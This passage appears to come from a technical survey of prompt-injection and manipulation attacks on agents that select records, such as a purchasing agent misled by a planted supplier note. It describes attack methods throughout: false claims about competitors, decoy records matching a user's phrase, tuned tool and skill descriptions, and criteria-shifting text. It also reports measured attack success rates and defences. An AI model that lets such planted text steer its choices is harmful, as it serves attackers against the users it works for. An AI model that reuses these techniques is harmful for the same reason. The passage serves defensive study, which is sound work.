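Content scoring stopped every direct attack but no laundered ones, because the agent's paraphrase of an attack looks harmless. The lineage rule recognised repeated claims from untrusted sources but failed when a summary broke the link to the source or a trusted tool repeated the text. In a smaller test with three models, Louck made the lineage rule refuse whenever the history was unclear. This stopped laundering through summaries, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history, and attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

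Louck wrote all the competing rules himself, as simplified versions of published defences. The capability rule failed because he had it assume that memory is clean, so its failure is weak evidence about capability systems that also label what they store. In a separate, more informative test of content scoring, a model scored each memory for malice, and Louck varied the threshold for blocking. The strictest threshold stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action. When the threshold let all the legitimate actions through, it also let through 25.9% of the laundered attacks.

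### Fixing the origin at the time of writing

Louck's remedy is to record where a text came from when it enters storage and never to infer this from the text later. A monitor outside the model assigns a label according to the channel: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The labels have an order, with untrusted at the bottom, then agent, then trusted. If the agent or a tool produces a new item y from the items x₁ to xₙ, then

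label(y) ≤ min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

so one untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted. A summary of D's note keeps the low label however neutral its wording.

An untrusted memory may inform an answer, but it may not cause a consequential action unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question or the user approves that exact action. When Louck removed the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. When he kept the labels but removed the option of confirmation by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

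The labels have to survive when the text is later rewritten. Louck tested this with Mem0, a commercially used memory system that condenses and merges what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it. The defence worked because the monitor keeps the labels in its own record, which Mem0 can't edit. Louck also had a program check every reachable state of a small formal model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation. He relies partly on a hand-written argument to extend that result to systems of any size.

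The scheme depends on the monitor labelling each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted source, the monitor will still label its output as trusted. Louck acknowledges that the scheme also does not stop untrusted memories from biasing an answer.

Louck's rule is hard to apply to a purchase. All five identifiers come from the platform, so a check on the identifier's origin alone would approve D. The rule instead checks whether any untrusted item promotes the value the agent is about to use. But almost every supplier uses its note to recommend its own record, so a strict version would send nearly every order to the manager for approval. The labels would be more useful earlier, if ordinary code used them to keep the suppliers' notes, and any summary of them, out of the step that makes the choice.

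### Programs written before reading

A prepared plan can provide that separation. Piet and colleagues argue that agents working on websites should by default write a complete program from the user's request before running it on live data, an approach they call compile-and-execute. The program may loop over records, compare values and branch, but the data it reads cannot add instructions.

In the notation of the previous section, let π be the program, written from the developer's instructions s and the user's request u before the planted text x arrives. Then

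P(π | s, u, x) = P(π | s, u)

The action a is the result of running the program π on the data it reads, so planted text can affect a only through comparisons and branches already in π. In the action-selector pattern, the developer must list the possible actions beforehand, whereas here a model can write a new program for a request nobody foresaw.

For the chairs, the program could run the same query over the platform's fields as an action selector would, so it would also select A. It could then pass the notes to a model without tools, which would write the remarks on delivery. But if the manager had asked for the supplier with the most helpful terms, the program might need a model to compare the notes before selecting a supplier, and D could then influence the result without changing the program.

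Chow and colleagues built an agent of this kind, called Baya. For each website, they first prepared a typed interface, a documented set of functions such as "search products". When a task arrives, a coding model with no access to the website searches the documentation, writes a Python program, and tests it against simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the live site.

If the run fails, the coding model may revise the program up to three times. An attacker could exploit these revisions, because error messages can contain text from the site. Baya therefore returns only diagnostics that the interface itself generates, such as a notice that a search filter is invalid. An interface function that repeated part of a product review in its error message would break this rule. Chow and colleagues place that failure outside their threat model.

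With three models, Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. An agent that chose each step after reading the page completed 66.7% with the same interface and 55.1% with only a browser. Fixing the program in advance evidently doesn't have to reduce the number of completed tasks. But Baya also used about twice as many tokens per task as the agent with the same interface and ran inside a full coding environment, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from planning before reading. Baya cost $0.70 per task against $0.34, and took 327 seconds against 87.

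The security test had 84 attacked cases on a code-hosting site and a forum. Baya took no step towards an attacker's goal with any of three models. On average, the agent with the same interface took such a step in 16.2% of cases and the browser-only agent in 25.5%, including attacks that began but never finished. The two comparison agents completed attacks in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%. The case for Baya therefore rests more on its structure than on preventing many completed attacks.

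In 616 of 627 executions, no retrieved content reached a model while the program ran. In the other 11, a model without tools read some of it to classify reviews, match descriptions or summarise text. Piet and colleagues had expected more such cases, judging that 19% of 860 WebArena tasks would need a model at run time. They classified those tasks by hand, assuming complete interfaces and running no agent. The two sets of tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap, but Baya's programs also relied on string comparison, and 105 of them referred to a function for approximate matching. Code that compares strings can't follow an injected instruction, but it can still pick the wrong record. For instance, a search for the word "small" would miss a reviewer who complains of tight ear cups without using that word.

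Baya's guarantee does not cover redirection. Chow and colleagues exclude what they call outcome manipulation, such as a seller getting an agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted. D's main aim is of this kind. Whether a compiled purchasing agent resists D depends on whether its program lets the supplier's prose affect the selection.

Somebody also has to prepare the interface. Chow and colleagues did this by hand, partly because websites' own interfaces have gaps. The forum's interface covered only 33% of its tasks. Piet and colleagues warn against having a model build the interface by exploring live pages, because a planted review could lead it to write a "get reviews" function that also sends data to the attacker. Every later program that called the function would then send data too. They recommend building such functions from trusted material, or having software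 and people check them before use.

### Committed writes and adaptive reads

A program written in advance cannot easily handle a search in which each step depends on what the previous one found. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) fixes only the writes in advance and lets the agent adapt its reads. It is meant for small models that run on local machines.

Suppose a user writes, "Move event 24 to the time Ben suggests in his email". The planner is a model call that receives only this request and the tool documentation. It commits to calling the rescheduling tool with event 24 and a placeholder for the time. Later steps cannot add, remove or reorder writes.

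The reader then searches for Ben's email. It can make up to ten read-only calls, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. Next, code collects possible times from what the reader found, and a model called the binder chooses one from the list. The binder can also answer that none fits or that the user should decide, but it cannot write its own value. If a write action includes free text, such as a message body, another model call composes it.

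Last comes the mediator, which is ordinary code. It checks every argument that determines whom or what a write affects, such as a recipient, an amount or an object's identifier. Xu and colleagues call these authority arguments. Let G(q) be the set of values and short phrases in the request q. The mediator allows a write only if

v ∈ G(q) for every authority argument v

or the user has confirmed the value. The match must be exact, so a request that mentions 100 does not permit a payment of 1. Here the event number is in the request and the call goes ahead. If Ben's email also contained an order to delete event 30, the planner would have committed no such call and nothing would happen.

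A web address counts as an authority argument even when the tool only reads, because a fetch can leak data, so the mediator rejects any address that the user did not state. Xu and colleagues tested this with injected instructions to fetch a page from the attacker's server. The undefended agent fetched the page in 85 of 168 runs, and CapLite did so in none.

No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 attacked runs of AgentDojo across 15 open-weight models, compared with 2,322 that succeeded against the undefended agent. Two further experiments, each on eight of the models, show that CapLite's parts depend on each other. Without the mediator, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add writes after reading, 53 succeeded, because some attackers' goals used only values that the user had already stated.

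Injected text can still affect which records the reader opens, what a message says and what the agent tells the user. It can also change dates and times, which the mediator does not treat as authority arguments, so a planted sentence could move event 24 to the wrong hour. The count of zero leaves out one attack whose only goal is to make the agent include a sentence in its answer. Xu and colleagues say that CapLite doesn't defend against this attack, and in the run they describe, CapLite repeated the sentence.

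For the purchasing agent, the identifier of the chosen record would be an authority argument. The manager didn't name a supplier in the request, so CapLite would stop and require the manager to confirm the choice. D could no longer get an order without the manager's approval. But the manager might still rely on the agent's account of the suppliers, which D's note can influence.

### A planted record that matches the description

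Users often describe the thing they want instead of giving its identifier. For these cases, Xu and colleagues considered a more convenient rule, which they call record grounding. If the agent finds a record whose name or other description exactly matches a phrase in the request, the mediator accepts that record's identifier. A user could then ask to cancel "the budget review" without looking up the event's number.

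To attack this rule, the attacker plants a copy of the target record, such as a calendar invitation or a shared file, with a new identifier and the user's own phrase as its description. The attacker also injects an instruction telling the agent to use the new identifier. The attack succeeds if the agent changes or deletes the planted record, or attaches it to an email it sends. Xu and colleagues ran the attack on eight models.

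| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 49 of 104 |
| CapLite with record grounding | 23 of 103 |
| CaMeL | 2 of 104 |
| CapLite as published | 0 of 104 |

CaMeL is an earlier system in which a model writes a program before reading, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from. The published version of CapLite ignores the matching description and accepts only an identifier that the user stated or confirmed. The two versions differ only in that rule, so the 23 successes show the harm done by accepting a matching description. This record grounding also had little benefit, changing the share of ordinary tasks completed by between −2.1 and +3.1 percentage points across the 15 models.

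As Xu and colleagues explain, a matching description shows what a record contains but not who created it. The same weakness would affect any select-only agent that finds records by searching text that outsiders can write. If the manager asked for "our usual chair supplier" and suppliers could choose their own display names, D could register under that phrase. Searching the platform's price and delivery fields would be safer because D does not control them.

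### The cost in completed tasks

CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks on average, against 59.4% for the undefended agent. With attacks present, CapLite completed 29.0% and the undefended agent 50.2%. CaMeL did about as well as CapLite, completing 24.9% of tasks without attacks and 27.2% with them. Nobody answered CapLite's requests for confirmation in these tests, so each request counted as a failure.

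Those requests explain only a small part of the loss. Xu and colleagues examined 1,046 failed runs without attacks and assigned each a main cause. In 42.8% the planner had committed the wrong writes or missed some, and in 38.4% the run finished without being blocked but the result was wrong. Tool errors caused 10.5% of the failures and requests for confirmation 8.0%. Most of the loss remained even without the mediator's checks. On the eight models used for the further experiments, removing the mediator raised completion from 25.6% to 31.2%, compared with 47.2% for the undefended agent.

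Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the planning ability of small models. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of these models did well on the same tasks when they could work step by step. Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of tasks without a defence and 27.8% with CapLite, and the largest model tested, with 35 billion parameters, fell from 90.7% to 42.3%. CapLite's plan is a fixed list of at most ten calls, and it cannot repeat a write for every record found or choose between writes based on what the reader finds. Baya's programs can do both, but they were written by stronger models with hand-built interfaces and tested on a different benchmark, so the two systems' completion rates are not directly comparable. Baya also lacks one of CapLite's protections, because its programs can take a recipient or a record's identifier from untrusted data.

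## How stored text changes which record an agent chooses

The purchasing agent's three tools and prepared records don't keep supplier D's note out of its decision. Only experiments can show how often a note like D's would succeed. In published tests on agents that choose among software packages, tools or products, attackers' success rates ranged from 0% to more than 90%, partly because the models differed and partly because the researchers counted different things.

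### Counting changed choices

Clean runs, without the planted text, again supply the baseline. If the agent picks the attacker's option in a share p of the clean runs and a share q of the attacked ones, the text accounts for q − p. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, who tested how agents choose among similar tools, also divide this gain by the room left for it:

normalised gain = (q − p) / (1 − p)

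If a note raises D's share from 2% to 60%, the normalised gain is 59%. A note that raises it from 70% to 88% has almost the same normalised gain, although it changes far fewer choices.

The clean rate matters most when the options differ in quality, because an agent may have good reasons to pick the attacker's option anyway. A measured clean rate is a safer baseline than the rate random choice would give, such as 20% for each of five interchangeable tools or 50% for each of two identical options, because agents don't choose at random.

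Researchers also differ in what they count as a choice. They can ask the agent which option it would pick, or give it a tool and record the argument it passes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, compared the two methods on 72 attacked choices between software packages, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model named the attacker's package in 59 choices and passed it to an installation tool in 58, but the two methods disagreed on 19 of the 72 choices (26.4%). Random variation probably explains little of this, since the same model changed only one answer when it received 47 identical questions twice. The argument passed to the tool is the result that matters for a select-only agent, so a test that only asks for a recommendation can get the average right and still be wrong about many individual choices.

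### One false sentence about a competitor

The experiment by Louck and colleagues resembles the purchasing agent's task. A user asks a coding agent to add a software package to a project, and the agent must choose between two catalogue entries. Each entry has structured fields, including the latest release date and a flag for packages that are no longer supported. Below them is the publisher's description.

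In the attacked version, one package's description contains a false sentence about the other package, such as a claim that its developers have stopped maintaining it. The sentence contains no instruction. The publisher posts it under its own name, through the ordinary channel, in the only entry it controls. The fields favour the honest package but do not directly contradict the claim. Louck and colleagues built 24 pairs of entries from four package ecosystems and ran each pair at three strengths of evidence for the honest package, for a total of 72 choices.

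Given an installation tool, gpt-oss-120b called it on the attacker's package in 58 of 72 choices (80.6%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 43 (59.7%) and GPT-5.5 in none. In a larger set of 90 choices where the agent only had to name a package, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's every time and gpt-oss-120b chose it 66 times. Without the false sentence, neither of these two models made a wrong choice in 180 control runs, so the sentence accounts for nearly all of the effect.

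Thirteen more models, which also only named a package, chose the attacker's in 426 of 840 cases (50.7%). Rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo and did not fall steadily as model size increased. Claude Opus 5 named the attacker's package in 10 of 24 cases, but in nine others its provider returned a refusal and no text. Those 10 are two thirds of the 15 cases in which it made a choice.

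Louck and colleagues found that a valid digital signature confirming who had published the package did little to stop the attack, which succeeded in all 72 choices without the signature and in 69 of 72 with it. In 36 of the 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. A signature can show that D wrote the note, but it is not evidence that the note's claim about supplier A is true.

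The models' explanations did not conceal what had influenced their choices. When the installation tool also required a reason, the stated reason never named a different package from the one in the call. The purchasing manager might therefore see the false claim in the agent's message and could catch the error by checking it. But a manager who doesn't check could mistake a claim about a competitor for a sound reason for the choice.

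Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the attacker's package in all 72 cases when the user asked for the one that was "actively maintained", but in only 45 (62.5%) when the user asked for the one with the more recent date in the release field. In one reply the model quoted both dates correctly and then chose the package with the older one, because the description called it the successor. The purchasing manager has told the agent to rely on the platform's fields, which should help, but this result suggests the instruction alone would not be enough.

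The attack worked much less well in a shopping test where the agent had to choose by star rating and each listing displayed its rating. False claims about what the rating meant changed 4 of 59 choices by gpt-oss-120b, and false claims about a product's condition or origin changed 2 of 59. In other shopping scenarios, the attacker claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued, and no field showed whether this was true. The same model switched in 39 of 75 cases (52%). Louck and colleagues had dropped 15 other scenarios because the agent chose the promoted product even without the claim. They describe the scenarios as another group's work, but their reference list credits the source paper to the same three authors, so this is not an independent replication.

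Louck and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the agent can check the claim against a displayed value. If they are right, D has more to gain from its claim about a handling fee, which no platform field records, than from disputing a delivery time that the agent can read.

The purchasing agent compares five records instead of the experiment's two, and reads them through separate calls. D also can't see its rivals' prices, whereas the publishers in the experiment could read their competitors' entries in full. The experiment's rates therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for the chairs. But the decision has the same form, and the experiment shows that one factual sentence can change an argument that a select-only agent controls.

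### Six beliefs an attacker can target

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which supplied the threat model for supplier D, covers more ways to influence a decision than false claims about a competitor. A case counts as an injection if it meets three conditions. First, the attacker controls text that the agent encounters during the user's task. Second, the user's request either fixes the decision or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result. Third, accepting the text would cause a harmful outcome that the researchers defined in advance.

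In one case, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorised refund in that record is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the submitted evidence. The buyer may submit evidence but has no authority to set the refund, so the claim is an injection. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false story about damage would count as misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

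Authority is harder to judge than the other two conditions. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed on the authority condition in 84.7% of them, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the others. After revisions, Zhang and colleagues kept 90 cases: 28 in office work, 31 in software projects and 31 in marketplace disputes.

Within each case, the researchers kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome fixed and changed only the belief that the planted text targeted. They wrote up to three texts for each belief, for a total of 1,343, plus one text per case that combined several beliefs. The table describes the six beliefs in the refund case and gives average success rates across five models without a defence.

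| Belief | What the buyer's text conveys | All cases | Structured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | a demand for the higher refund | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| The rule for choosing | policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 14.7% |
| The consequences of an action | a lower refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| The available actions | the system can't process a lower refund | 19.0% | 19.2% |
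| The meaning of a value | the displayed amount leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 14.4% |
| The current state | the authorised total is the higher sum | 18.6% | 23.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs, with a 95% interval from 13.3% to 21.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate (11.1%) and DeepSeek V3.1 the highest (23.2%). Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-5 fell in between. The combined texts succeeded in 21.8% of runs.

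The last column covers the 52 cases in which the harm is a different tool call or is in a discrete argument, such as an amount, a recipient or an identifier. In the other 38 cases, the harm is in prose the agent writes. The last column is more relevant here because a select-only agent's choice is a discrete argument. In those 52 cases, a false statement about the current state succeeded more than twice as often as a plain demand. Demands worked better on prose, where they succeeded 22.9% of the time.

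Some of these gaps may reflect differences between the cases, because not every case had a usable text for every belief. The pattern still held in the 37 cases that did, where plain demands succeeded 9.4% of the time and false statements about the current state succeeded 21.8% of the time. Across all 90 cases, however, only the advantage of false rules over plain demands was clearly larger than the sampling uncertainty.

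One of the marketplace cases is close to a select-only decision, because the agent must either approve or deny a refund for a camera. To get a denial, the seller tried a plain demand and a long text that combined several arguments, and neither worked on any of the five models. An invented report from a service centre worked on three. These are single runs and can't establish a rate, but they show that a stronger-looking attack can do worse than one false claim.

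Averaging over texts also understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. Each case had at most 18 texts aimed at a single belief. Zhang and colleagues counted the cases in which at least one of these texts succeeded, and for the average model this was 51.4 of the 90 cases (57%). An attacker who plants one note before the run can't choose the successful text in advance, but a supplier who rewrites its note every week and watches its orders might find one.

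Every request in the benchmark also specifies the outcome or names the source that should determine it, which helps agents in a way that ordinary requests may not. A model labelled GLM-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to a sample of the attacks, and when either agent explicitly rejected the planted text, it cited the source with authority about 99% of the time. A manager who asks only for "the best supplier" gives the agent no such source to cite. Attacks could succeed more often on requests like that, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

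The same labels suggest that false facts are harder to notice than demands. When Sonnet 4.5 explicitly rejected an attack aimed at its goal, it called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time. It did so least often when rejecting texts about the current state or the meaning of a value. This is a problem for any defence that depends on recognising suspicious wording.

### Why rules about tools stop few of these attacks

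The agent in the refund case has to issue a refund whether or not the buyer lies, so a rule that permits the refund tool also permits the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Progent, a system in which a model writes rules for which tools and arguments a task may use, and can update those rules during the run. Attacks succeeded in 15.4% of runs with Progent and 17.0% without a defence, a difference within the sampling uncertainty. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 95.3% without a defence to 74.9% with Progent.

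In logs from GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the two agents made 116 calls that carried out the attacker's aim. Progent blocked eight of them, all through checks on arguments rather than its list of permitted tools. DRIFT, a defence that checks calls against a planned sequence of tools and a list of expected parameters, blocked three of 57 such calls. These results are to be expected because the attacks mostly used the expected tools and changed values that the agent had to look up during the run.

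On office tasks, Progent cut attack success from 14.8% to 6.4%, but it also cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 92.1% to 43.6%, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent could not finish its work. On software projects, where most tasks still succeeded, attacks succeeded slightly more often with Progent (25.1%) than without it (23.4%).

CaMeL, the system that tracks where each value came from, reduced attack success to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks (60 of 450 runs). An agent that rarely completes its task has few chances to cause harm, which may explain part of the low attack rate. Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for CaMeL that required values such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. This protects a refund when the amount is in the order record. They adapted all the defences to their own agent, and the original systems might perform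 differently.

The package experiment shows why such a policy is hard to adjust for a select-only agent. The user doesn't name a package, so every candidate has to come from the catalogue. Louck and colleagues found that CaMeL refused all 348 honest choices under a strict policy, which trusts no name found by a search, and stopped none of 131 successful attacks under a permissive one. A third policy, which trusted a package name if it came from the package's own publisher, also stopped none, because the attacker was the publisher of its own package.

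On the trading platform, such a policy would likewise have to allow D or refuse every supplier.

### Praise for the attacker's own option

Supplier D could praise its own chairs, as honest suppliers do, without mentioning its rivals or inventing a platform rule. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a false claim on a subject where the supplier is the proper source is misinformation, not an injection, but it can still change which record the agent chooses.

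In the ToolTweak experiment, Sneh and colleagues gave agents five tools that could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. One provider could rewrite its tool's name and description but not its parameters. A model proposed a new version, the researchers measured how often the agent selected it across 100 requests, and the model used that result to propose the next version. They ran ten rounds and kept the best version. For comparison, they added the same short, untuned passage of praise to each tool's description. The figures are averages over ten kinds of task.

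| Model | No attack | Tuned name and description | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

Keeping the best of ten rounds inflates the tuned figures a little. A tool with a true selection rate of 20% would reach about 26% by chance in the best of ten independent rounds of 100 requests. That six-point gain is far too small to explain a rise to 81.6%. The fixed praise didn't benefit from picking the best round, yet it beat the tuned text on five of the six models. An attacker evidently didn't need usage statistics or repeated rewriting to get most of the effect, at least on these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

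Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, found a similar preference in agents choosing among skill files. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and made four altered copies of each. Each copy's description differed from the original's by one sentence, which exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or presented it as well maintained or trustworthy. An agent then chose between the original and one copy for a suitable task. Over 2,000 trials for each of four models, including GPT-5, the agents chose the altered copy 77.6% of the time on average. Exaggeration and urging had the largest effects.

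Random choice would give the baseline of 50%. A copy with a neutral sentence added would be a better control, because an agent might prefer the longer description regardless of its content.

Both experiments mainly measure how text affects an agent's choice between equivalent options. The tools could do the same job and the skills were functionally identical, so the agent had no strong reason to disregard the praise. Praise might not be enough to make an agent choose supplier D, which charges $2,400 more than A, when the manager has asked for the cheapest qualifying supplier. Praise would matter more if two suppliers charged nearly the same price, or if the manager had asked for good quality and left the agent to decide what that meant.

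Stored text can also affect the choice before the agent sees any options. In a large catalogue, a search system first picks a few records for the agent to compare, so

P(selected) = P(retrieved) × P(selected | retrieved)

Saha and colleagues raised the first factor by adding a short string of words to a skill file. They chose the words by trial and error, using the search system's scores. The altered file outscored the original in 86.14% of cases and reached the top ten in 80% when ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category. When the ranking also counted downloads, as ClawHub's does, altered files with an average number of downloads still won 74.14% of comparisons. The purchasing agent lists all five records, so the first factor is 1 in that example. On a platform with thousands of suppliers, D could gain orders by appearing in more searches, even if its note had no effect on the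 agent's comparison.

### Changing the goal or the criteria

Stored text can also change an agent's choice by shifting what the agent is looking for. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this objective drifting. In its example, a user tells a shopping agent to prefer cheaper products. The attacker spreads short passages through product descriptions and search results, each making another consideration, such as brand, seem a little more important. No single passage looks like an attack, but together they lead the agent to give price less weight.

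Success rates for this kind of attack ranged from 5.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 92.2% against Qwen-3. The rate against GPT-5.1 was 73.7%, but only 21.5% when planted text tried to add a separate task to the user's. Like the experiment by Chang and colleagues, these results suggest that outsiders can influence how a model performs the user's own task even if it resists added actions fairly well.

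The attacker in AgentLAB is much stronger than D because it can plant text in several places and revise it in response to the agent's actions, whereas D writes a single note before the agent starts. The rates Jiang and colleagues report are therefore better read as a warning about platforms where one seller controls many listings than as an estimate for the five chair suppliers.

An attacker can also change an agent's criteria without altering the records. In *A Finger on the Scale*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that load a skill telling them how to compare options. The attacker wrote part of that skill, adding plausible principles, tie-breaking rules and examples that favoured one option. The attacker could not change the request, the candidates or their order, or tell the agent to choose that option. The researchers improved the text using only the agent's final answers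 as feedback.

In a shopping task, agents using the altered skill chose the target brand 81% of the time, up 44 percentage points from about 37% with the clean skill. In a choice among five Python packages, they chose the target 63% of the time, up 63 points from about 0%. The package attack therefore changed a larger share of choices, although the shopping attack had the higher final rate. As a share of the choices that did not already go to the target, the gains were 70% for shopping and 63% for packages. Every answer was a valid option in the required format, so a format check would have found nothing wrong.

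Precompiling the records does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never touches them. Suppose the purchasing company installed an outside firm's guide to comparing suppliers, and the guide heavily favored fast delivery and long experience. Every price, date and certificate on the platform could be correct, and the agent might still choose D because D delivers in nine days. The manager's request for the cheapest qualifying supplier conflicts with the guide, so the agent has a reason to reject the guide's advice, but it would not have that reason if the manager had asked for "the most suitable supplier".

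## Defences that look at wording

Supplier D's note can affect the purchasing agent's choice only if the agent reads it. Wording-based defences mark, detect or remove text in what the agent reads because it sounds like an instruction or a manipulation. D's demand that the agent select record D is an obvious target, but its claim about a handling fee looks like an ordinary remark.

### How the four kinds work

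Suppose the agent has called its reading tool and the platform has returned D's record, but the record has not yet joined the context.

Spotlighting marks a tool's result as external text. In one version, ordinary code puts a marker before and after the result, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything in between as data. Other versions encode the text or insert a special character throughout it. The code marks text based on where it came from, so it doesn't have to analyse the content. But the model still reads all of the text and has to apply the rule itself.

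The Sandwich defence repeats the user's request after each tool result, whatever the result contains. The agent would read the manager's request, then D's note, then the request again, so the manager's criteria would be the last thing it reads before its next decision.

A classifier labels each tool result safe or suspicious before it joins the context, and code can then block the suspicious ones. The simplest classifiers match patterns, such as "ignore" followed by "previous instructions". Others are small language models trained on labelled examples, which can recognise some rephrasings. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that his own pattern-matching tool detected about 92% of attacks that openly override earlier instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler ones that lack the usual keywords.

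Blocking the whole record would also keep the manager from seeing any honest remarks in D's note, so some defences delete only the planted passage. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate model call. The model checks whether the tool's result contains an injection and, if so, copies out the injected passage. Code then searches the result for the same words in the same order, allowing other characters between them because the copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation. The code deletes the match and passes the rest to the agent. DRIFT's isolator works at the same point in the loop, using a model to find and mask instructions that conflict with the user's request.

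### Results against overt commands

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with an agent running on GPT-4.1. In AgentDojo, the planted text is a command, often under a heading such as "Important Messages". For each of the attacker's goals, the researchers tried four styles of attack and counted a success if any of them worked.

| Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
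|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Repeated request | 29.9% | 76.4% |
| DeBERTa, a small trained classifier | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 72.0% |

More than half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 as an agent, but as a guard it missed only 0.13% of the contaminated results. Weaker guards missed more. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2%, which fell to 15.7% when the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. They also ran a program that generates new attack templates and keeps the ones that work. Its five best templates against the protected agent succeeded only 0.34% of the time. The templates still contain commands, so this result is weak evidence about false claims such as D's.

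A second benchmark shows how much these results depend on the setting. In *INFUSE* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues attacked agents that run shell commands and so are far from read-only. In one example, a comment in a program file contains an instruction to upload a private key. To compare defences, they chose 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks on this subset succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% over the whole benchmark.

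The most effective defence was instruction hardening, which means explicitly telling the agent not to follow instructions it finds in outside material. This reduced the average attack success rate across five models to 14.3%. Delimiters that also named the type of source reduced it to 25.7%. Paraphrasing the outside text before the agent read it left the rate at 41.9%, and made attacks slightly more successful on two of the models. With the ready-made guard models Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, the rates were 43.8% and 44.0%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the guards being designed for conversations, not for instructions hidden in files.

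The comparison is rough because, for four of the five models, the researchers tested hardening, delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks. The model that judged whether an attack had succeeded also tended to miss successes, compared with human reviewers. Hardening's effect on task completion varied widely, from a rise of 42.4 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to a fall of 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B.

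Delimiters lowered attack success by 32.5 points here and by only 3 in the AgentDojo test. The two experiments used different agents, models and markers, so neither figure is a safe estimate for another system.

### Why false facts get through

The task-tampering benchmark by Zhang and colleagues varies the belief an attack targets while keeping its harmful outcome fixed, so it can separate commands from false facts. The table shows average attack success across five models for all attacks and for three of the six beliefs. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

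| Defence | All attacks | The goal | The meaning of a value | The current state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |

DRIFT's isolator had the lowest overall attack success rate of the three defences. It cut the success of attacks on the agent's belief about its goal by 84%, and of attacks on its beliefs about the rule for choosing, the consequences of an action and the available actions by about 75–80%. It was much weaker against the two kinds of text that most resemble ordinary information, cutting the success of false statements about the current state by 35% and of attacks on the meaning of a value by only 23%. D's handling-fee claim is an attack on the meaning of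 a value, because it tells the agent what a displayed price means.

Logs from GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show where the difference arises. The isolator completely removed 78.2–85.1% of the texts that targeted the goal, but only 26.2–34.3% of those about the current state or the meaning of a value. Let q be an attack's success rate without a defence and r the share of planted texts the isolator removes. If the remaining texts are as effective as before, the new success rate is

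(1 − r) q

With r at 80% and q at 15.0%, attacks on the goal should succeed about 3% of the time. With r at 30% and q at 18.6%, false statements about the current state should succeed about 13% of the time. The measured rates were 2.4% and 12.1%. The match is approximate, since the removal rates come from two of the five models, but it suggests most of the gap between the two kinds of attack comes from what the isolator fails to remove. This is consistent with the logs, in which the two agents followed false facts of either kind that got past the isolator about as often as they did without a defence.

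The results are worse for marketplace disputes, the setting closest to the purchasing agent's. In those 31 cases, the isolator reduced the success rate of demands from 8.0% to 1.3%, but that of false statements about the current state only from 17.4% to 16.7%. Attacks on the meaning of a value succeeded 7.9% of the time with or without the isolator.

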